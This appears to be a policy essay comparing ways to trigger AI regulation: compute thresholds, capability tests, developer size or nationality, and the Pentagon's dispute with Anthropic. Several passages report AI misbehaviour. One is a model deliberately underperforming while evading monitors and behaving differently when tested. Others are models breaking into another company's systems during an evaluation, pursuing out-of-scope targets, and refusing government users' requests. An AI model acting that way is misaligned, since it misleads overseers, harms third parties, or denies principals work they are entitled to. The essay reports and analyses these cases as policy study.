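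In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer added newer figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that developers pace their work using limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan responded that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a comparison Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, also lists three versions of Claude Sonnet with similar losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

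These comparisons are a strong argument against a trigger that counts only pretraining. They are weaker evidence against the European total, which includes reinforcement learning, because they don't show how much compute reinforcement learning used. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate training, the total will at least include that growth. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

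### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Meta used distillation for its smaller Llama 4 models, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute is about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

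The teacher model's training is the largest item that the Commission lets developers leave out of the compute count. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and releases a student model that used 5 × 10^24. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission about the student, although it may be almost as capable as the teacher, which used five times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the student, but would first have to notice it.

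The teacher's compute is excluded because a tiny model for summarizing emails could otherwise count as a systemic risk simply for having been distilled from a very large one. Counting it would replace false negatives with false positives, probably a great many of them, since distilled models are cheap to run and developers make them for routine work.

### Compute spent at run time

A developer or user can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but only 10^24 if extra compute at run time made up the difference. None of the thresholds surveyed there attaches any duty to compute used in this way.

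Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, a product that makes a Claude model a far better programmer, without more training, by letting it work with outside software and data. Since customers choose the tools and how much to spend on running the model, two customers can get very different capabilities from the same product, even though the training FLOP count is the same for both. But run-time compute costs money with each use, so a capability that depends on it is less available to an attacker with little money than one built in by training.

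### Small models with one dangerous skill

Training compute has never been a good proxy for some dangers. A model that only designs proteins might help someone make a toxin, yet take very little compute to train. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it found none.

The European rules for general-purpose models would probably exclude such a model anyway. The Commission's guidelines use two criteria, which are more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. They list a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a protein model of any size.

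Lowering the cut-off would be a poor solution. The guidelines list several ordinary models with between one and four billion parameters that took around 10^23 FLOP to train, and a cut-off low enough to cover specialized biology models would also cover all of these. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and would leave them partly to other laws, which is sensible where those laws exist.

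### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers rarely reveal their training compute, so most of the argument about 10^26 had relied on outside estimates. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The figure therefore can't be explained by the kind of undercount that Heim and Koessler's method would now produce.

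According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considered compute essential to AI development, but wanted regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

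The disclosure is surprising partly because Anthropic had expected its models to grow. In early 2025, the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

The word "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took about 10^27. If both models did exceed 10^26, a cut-off at that level still covers them but misses other Claude models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

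This is a serious problem for the American state laws. California requires a transparency report for each new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could release a frontier model below that threshold without filing one, even if a larger model had already brought the company under the law. Officials might not find out, because the law doesn't require developers to report the compute of models below the threshold. In this case they learned of the gap because a developer chose to publish the information, somewhat to its own disadvantage, according to McCandlish.

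The cut-off also covers some weaker models while missing stronger ones. CSIS's May 2026 count placed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, above 10^26. GPT-4.5 scored below o3 on the capability index, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Yet most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the cut-off.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a cut-off of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress, but the link between compute and capability would keep weakening after the change.

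### How many models the thresholds catch

The published counts are all out of date or incomplete. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 ends in mid-2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens more within months. The total by December 2026 is probably between 50 and 100. CSIS's May count of three models above 10^26 was probably too low. Epoch AI's main forecast was about 30 of these by the start of 2027, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests the true number is closer to the ten in Epoch AI's low scenario.

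How many of these are false positives depends on what the trigger is supposed to find. If the target is a model at or near the frontier when it comes out, some models on Epoch AI's list are clear false positives. Six of the 33 used no more than about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimates, and none of them led the field. Two came from the start-up Inflection, and one each from Mistral, Aramco, Huawei and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Three others, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video, so they are unlikely to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, although the EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include other harms to society. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, which were large but trailed the leaders, bring the total to eleven, a third of the list.

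The proportion of false positives is much higher if the threshold is meant to identify models near the frontier now. Older models such as GPT-4 remain above it. Perhaps ten to fifteen models are close to the frontier at any one time, so if 50 to 100 are above 10^25, roughly 70 to 90 percent of them are false positives by this standard. Restricting those models would achieve little, because customers can already buy better ones, but requiring developers to keep their safety documents up to date would be only a small burden.

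False positives are currently less of a problem at the 10^26 threshold. The three models on CSIS's list were all near the frontier at release, and the threshold's main weakness is the models it misses. That may change as large training runs become common. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 and warns that so many could make the threshold hard to operate within a few years.

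## Capability tests as the trigger

A regulator worried about cyberattacks could test how well a model attacks computers, rather than count the operations used to train it. The largest AI developers already run such tests to decide which safeguards their models need. Their safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but most of what outsiders know about capability triggers still comes from companies applying them to themselves.

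### From a feared harm to a duty

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is a good example. The feared harm is a severe cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the capability that could lead to one. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

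OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. When experts set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system, it found new flaws and combined them into attacks that took control of the machine. OpenAI's staff looked at all the results together, with no cut-off score, and judged that Astra fitted the definition. The company then had to secure the model more strictly during development and strengthen its safeguards before release.

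Neither ExploitBench nor the experts' attacks fully match the definition. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, while the definition covers unknown ones. The experts' attacks came closer to the feared harm, but the ones OpenAI describes involved only one browser and one operating system, and the definition requires "many".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" for each danger, the least a model would have to be able to do to cause severe harm. It adds a lower alert threshold, which the company checks with "early warning" tests. When a model reaches that threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level rather than automatically adding safeguards. If it still seems far away, they may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test was too easy, but a company in a hurry to release a model will also be tempted to do it.

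Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names no tests in advance. The company dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be much more cautious than the real threshold required. It now promises to argue from the best evidence it has at the time. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, so outsiders can't be sure whether a model has crossed the threshold until Anthropic decides.

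The three companies have similar thresholds for biological weapons and differ mostly in the evidence and the consequences. ASL-3 in the table stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's set of protections against misuse and theft of a model.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | "High": could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
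| Evidence | Whatever the company judges best, set out in a risk report every three to six months | Benchmarks and expert assessments | Early warning tests, with an alert threshold below the critical level |
| Consequence | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Safeguards before release | A response plan, usually with safeguards; a written safety case before most outside releases |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

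Anthropic has also loosened the link between the threshold and the consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 it has instead listed what the whole industry should do at each threshold, and said it can't promise to follow the list if other companies don't. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so for future capability levels it mostly recommends a strong argument that catastrophe has not become more likely.

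### Who runs the test and who decides

Anthropic's own experts draft its risk report, and two executives decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. Outside review is required if the trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds Google DeepMind's new governance section thin and the company's accountability to outsiders limited.

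The company chooses the test, runs it and interprets the score, and a positive result costs it money and causes delays. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework", and calls for independent auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that developers can classify their own models quickly but without verification, while legislatures set thresholds with more authority but slowly and coarsely. They propose that an independent body certify the classification.

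The companies have several times applied safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous, although one could expect this arrangement to produce a long series of reassuring results.

### Precautionary activation

Under precautionary activation, safeguards start when a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, whereas an ordinary trigger lets the developer carry on as before when the evidence is unclear.

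In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its rules then required stronger protections both for a model that reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had not needed ASL-3 for its previous model, but it had begun preparing because it expected later models to be riskier, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The system card for Opus 4, the safety document published with the model, reports a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not find that the model had done so.

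OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate software. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review (Fortune, 2025). One staff member said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

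The test scores alone don't explain the decision. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted that the new model performed about as well as earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. The agent's extra tools may have made the difference, or OpenAI may have become more cautious. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as an example for other developers.

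When GPT-5 came out the following month, OpenAI again treated the model's reasoning version as High in biology while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It tightened security and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the threshold, so the precaution was not a false positive.

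Many other activations will be false positives, because the standard accepts them by design. Suppose a company activates safeguards whenever the chance that a model is over the threshold is at least 5 percent. Among models exactly at 5 percent, 19 out of 20 activations will be false positives, even if the company's estimates are perfect. By the formula for weighing errors, activation is still worthwhile if the benefit of restricting a dangerous model is more than 19 times the loss from restricting a harmless one. That is plausible for a filter on questions about pathogens, which most customers never trigger, but much less plausible for a ban.

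The safeguards for Astra imposed a greater burden than a filter would. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers, and says a significant number of projects were still on hold eleven days after the announcement. OpenAI also warned customers that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A two-week pause in some training that summer was instead a response to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation.

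Precautionary activation also sorts models less well as they improve. A developer can use a test to rule out danger only while its models fail the test. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it had already committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That duty depends on comparing a new model with an older one, which is easier than judging how close a model is to danger. If developers can't rule out danger for any new frontier model, a law might as well apply the duty to all of them.

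### Errors in the score

Sampling error affects any test with a limited number of tasks. Suppose a cut-off is 50 percent on a test of 100 tasks, and a model would succeed on 47 percent of all the tasks the test could have included. The standard error of its score, the typical size of a chance miss, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The model will therefore succeed on 50 or more of the tasks about 30 percent of the time and become a false positive. A model with a true rate of 53 percent will fall short about a quarter of the time.

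The 47 percent model would reach the cut-off only about 3 percent of the time on a test with 1,000 tasks, but almost half the time on a test with 20. Tests of dangerous skills are often small because experts have to write and check every task. If the developer tried the model on three fresh sets of 100 tasks, the chance of reaching the cut-off at least once would be about two thirds, so a rule has to specify in advance which run counts.

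A developer can reduce false negatives by setting an alert below the cut-off, as Google DeepMind does. On the 100-task test, an alert set at 42 would have a 95 percent chance of flagging a model whose true rate is 50 percent. But it would also, more than a third of the time, flag a model whose true rate is 40 percent.

Adding more tasks to a test doesn't help when the score depends on how testers set it up. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model reasons its way through unfamiliar environments. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes November 2026 results from ARC Prize, the test's maker. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, scored 100 percent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but if scores on a test of dangerous capabilities varied in the same way, the model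 would reach a legal cut-off of 80 percent only in the adapted setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, but the adapted one may be more informative for a test of danger, since an attacker can adapt the setup too.

The tested model can also differ from the one people use. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from a version with special access for security work, not from the product most customers get. With open models, which anyone can download and modify, the gap can widen after release. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200 of computing. If a developer tests such a model only with its safety training in place, an attacker can cheaply change the behavior that the developer measured.

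Leaked test items usually raise a model's score. If the tasks or their solutions were in its training data, the model may be recalling an answer instead of working it out, so a harmless model can look dangerous. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that it can't have memorized because nobody had reported them.

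A model will score too low on a capability test if elicitation is weak, meaning that the testers do too little to get its best performance, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or by taking the best of several attempts. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out both techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The effect can be large, since a model that succeeds on 10 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65 percent of the time. This matters most in hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, while a novice with ten laboratory protocols would have no quick way to find the good one.

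Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. It also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it when researchers told it to evade monitoring. A larger sample can't correct a score lowered by deliberate underperformance, because the error lowers the result on every task.

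### Tests compared with compute

Toh and Jain rank training compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities in increasing order of accuracy and cost. They would use compute to set a minimum level of control and dangerous-capability tests to determine which models need the strictest access rules.

But tests come later than a FLOP count, because a developer can only test a model that exists. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra after several days of evaluations, when staff were already working with the model and had to stop some of that work. Google DeepMind reduces this delay by assessing intermediate versions during development. Hacking and biology also need separate tests and experts, while a single compute threshold covers every kind of danger.

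Outsiders would find it hard to check either measure without the developer's cooperation. But a FLOP count leaves less room for judgment than deciding whether test scores and expert opinions show that a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Government testers could make that decision instead of the developer, and the federal government is preparing classified cyber tests.

### Whether scores predict harm

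For biology, the most direct evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference of about one person. The models of that period had nonetheless done very well on written biology tests.

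So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). Still, the trial suggests that good written plans and answers overstated what novices could do at a laboratory bench. It took place in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were introducing their biological safeguards, so both companies may well have activated them on false positives. The trial provides little evidence about experts or the much stronger models of late 2026.

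The evidence from cybersecurity is stronger because the tests can use real software. When Astra breaks out of a hardened browser in a test, it has done most of what an attacker would need it to do. OpenAI's security evaluation that summer removed much of the remaining doubt, when models working on a benchmark called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

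Even an accurate capability test does not measure whether a model will misbehave. After the break-in, OpenAI simulated the benchmark and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. On this one measure of unauthorized behavior, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A capability trigger would still class Astra as more dangerous, which is correct if an attacker gets past its safeguards.

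Supporters of capability triggers can reply that an imperfect test of danger is better than a good measure of size. The Claude models that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOPs would fall below the American threshold however accurately their compute was counted, but a hacking test could catch them. Testers can also reduce many of their errors by using more tasks and better elicitation. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks but weaker for biology. Written biology tests may mostly reward general knowledge, which also tends to grow with training compute, and high scores have so far poorly predicted what a novice can do in a laboratory.

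## Developer identity as the trigger

Officials can also base a restriction on who built a model, rather than on its compute count or hacking score. The rule then covers everything that developer makes, whether or not any particular model is dangerous. The trigger can be a trait shared by a class of companies, such as size or home country, or an official finding that one particular company can't be trusted.

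### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, make a detailed case for regulating firms instead of models. They accept that the law needs proxies, but argue that some serious risks come from how a company operates and can't be found by measuring a single model. A foreign government could steal a powerful training method that the company had guarded badly. A disloyal employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Or the company could own a highly capable agent that doesn't know how to make pathogens and a weaker model that does, and the danger would come from using them together.

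Supporters of developer-based triggers compare frontier AI with banking. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. They regulate banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, proposes another idea from finance, a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

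Regulating the firm also makes it less important to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a large developer could report on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, both at regular intervals and before major decisions. They also worry that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, since a bad result would bring them under the law. A company already covered because of its budget has less to gain from avoiding the test.

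Their sample trigger is $1 billion of spending on advanced AI research and development, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect that list to change more slowly than the list of leading models. Unlike revenue, which SB 53 uses, spending can identify a well-funded developer that has not yet sold anything.

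The sample wording, however, counts only research aimed at models with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical human's. Although a trigger based on developer spending would avoid arguments about counting FLOPs, a company could still dispute whether its research has that aim, or which salaries and chips belong in the total.

A developer might also split its research among subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. This seems right for subsidiaries, but it doesn't address an independent company that spends little because it starts from someone else's model.

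Small firms with dangerous models are a bigger problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had a dangerous capability, lawmakers could write a separate rule for them. If the capability spread widely, controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. In that case, they favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure while keeping the rule for large developers, whose models would still pose the newest risks.

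Caputo (2025) warned that rules aimed at large companies rest on the assumption that progress requires enormous pretraining runs. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed spending cut-off, like a fixed compute cut-off, would miss more and more firms capable of a given kind of harm. The spending cut-off would be more reliable for identifying the leading firms, as long as they keep spending more than everyone else.

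A size rule can do less after an open model is released because most of the people who modify the model will be far below any spending cut-off, though the original developer may be large. Lawmakers who want to use the developer's size as a trigger therefore have to attach the duty to the decision to release.

### A many-part size test

Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot measure, exempts open models from its definition of a covered system but would require a company to assess their risks before releasing them. The measure also has an unusually elaborate size test, which a company meets by exceeding any two of six limits.

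| Measure of size | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, where AI is a substantial part of the business | $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | $1 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $500 million |
| Yearly revenue from AI products | $500 million |
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP |
| Staff worldwide working on AI research, development, safety or deployment | 500 people |

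To avoid coverage, a company would have to stay within at least five of the limits, so changing one figure would seldom be enough. The test would also cover a start-up with no revenue that had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. But investors who put billions into a company usually value it highly, so exceeding both the funding and valuation limits is not much more informative than exceeding one.

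The company must also do substantial frontier research in California, either by having its main research site there or by employing at least 100 people there on frontier AI. This condition is easier to game, because a developer based elsewhere could keep 99 such employees in the state, sell to millions of Californians and remain exempt. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) noted that companies based in the state might change their research and investment decisions in response to the measure.

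Finally, the company must control a system above a capability level that a new state commission would set. Until then, a model could qualify by passing three of five kinds of professional exam, such as those for lawyers and accountants. Leading models have been passing such exams for years, so at first the condition would exclude few large developers. The test is loose given the heavy consequences. The commission could delay some increases in capability and fine a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue, and executives could face two to six years in prison for certain willful violations.

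### Restrictions based on nationality

Governments that restrict a foreign developer are often worried about what another state could make it do. Several governments restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in early 2025, soon after its chatbot became popular. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after finding that the company had not adequately explained what it collected. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, partly because a foreign government might order the company to hand over data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company in China without their consent. Downloads resumed after about two months, once DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

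The Italian and South Korean regulators were responding to DeepSeek's own conduct, so the company could address their objections. Australia's worry about orders from a foreign government would apply to any company under Chinese law, however carefully it handled data. Nationality is a reasonable proxy for that danger when a company stores data in China, because the company would find it hard to refuse its own government. It is a poor proxy when a hospital runs DeepSeek's open model on its own servers and sends nothing to China. The model might still contain hidden flaws or give politically slanted answers, but so might a model from any country, and testers can look for these problems directly, though they may not find them all.

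Three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation on September 8, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

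The advisory does not itself ban anything, but if officials turned it into a ban, they would need evidence about what each of the six companies did. A developer's being Chinese is at best weak evidence that it copied an American model. A ban on all Chinese developers would include any that had trained their models independently and exclude an American company that had used the same methods as the six.

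A developer's nationality is harder to change than a FLOP count, though a company can move its headquarters or find new owners. A ban based on nationality gives a foreign developer little incentive to improve its security or privacy practices, because doing so won't lift the ban.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court in May that the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it considers adversaries.

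The dispute began over a contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and existing law was unprepared for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department answered that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

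On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company.

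The department then issued formal designations under two different statutes. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the second statute. When Anthropic won in California, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

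| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| What it permits | Excluding the supplier from the department's national security systems | Barring the supplier from the department's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
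| Safeguards in the statute | Written finding that milder measures won't do; explanation to Congress | Written finding that milder measures won't do; notice and a chance to respond first, unless national security makes it urgent |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, August 27, 2026) | Lawful, 2–1 (D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026) |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The department's entire written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic had raised the risk by demanding restrictions, and raised it further by becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government told Lin that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the same restrictions had been in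 place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

She also found that the memo reflected a misunderstanding of the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department tested each new version before deploying it. The government's lawyers then focused on the possibility that Anthropic would sabotage a future version, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their only remaining claim was that they couldn't trust the company. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

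The procedure was also poor. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned that task to its intelligence under secretary. Nobody explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude.

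Her ruling covered the president's order, the contractor boycott and the § 3252 designation, so she was judging a much wider set of punishments than the appeals court.

### The appeals ruling and the request for rehearing

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI in wartime. In effect, they compared error costs and considered a false positive the less harmful mistake.

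In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample grounds for concern. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Lin had considered similar incidents and found them much less alarming. The refusals she considered came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An executive had once questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had confirmed that the company didn't object.

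Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, rather than for its views on AI regulation. He found the process fair because the department had notified the company promptly, given its reasons and let it respond. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it did not receive the determination itself, dated March 3, until March 19. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

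The courts conflict partly because the statutes are worded differently. A company that openly builds refusals into its product is hard to describe as an adversary, but it is certainly "any person", and its refusals could stop a system from working even if its motives are sincere. The wording can't explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's motive and about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first.

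The majority's concern about trained restrictions is reasonable but doesn't distinguish Anthropic very well, since other major developers also train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. The government's best reply is that Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits as well, which made a conflict during an operation more likely. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but the designation has to be justified by what it adds, which is mainly keeping Claude out of subcontractors' work. The government did defend the designation on this ground in California, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover subcontractors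 already.

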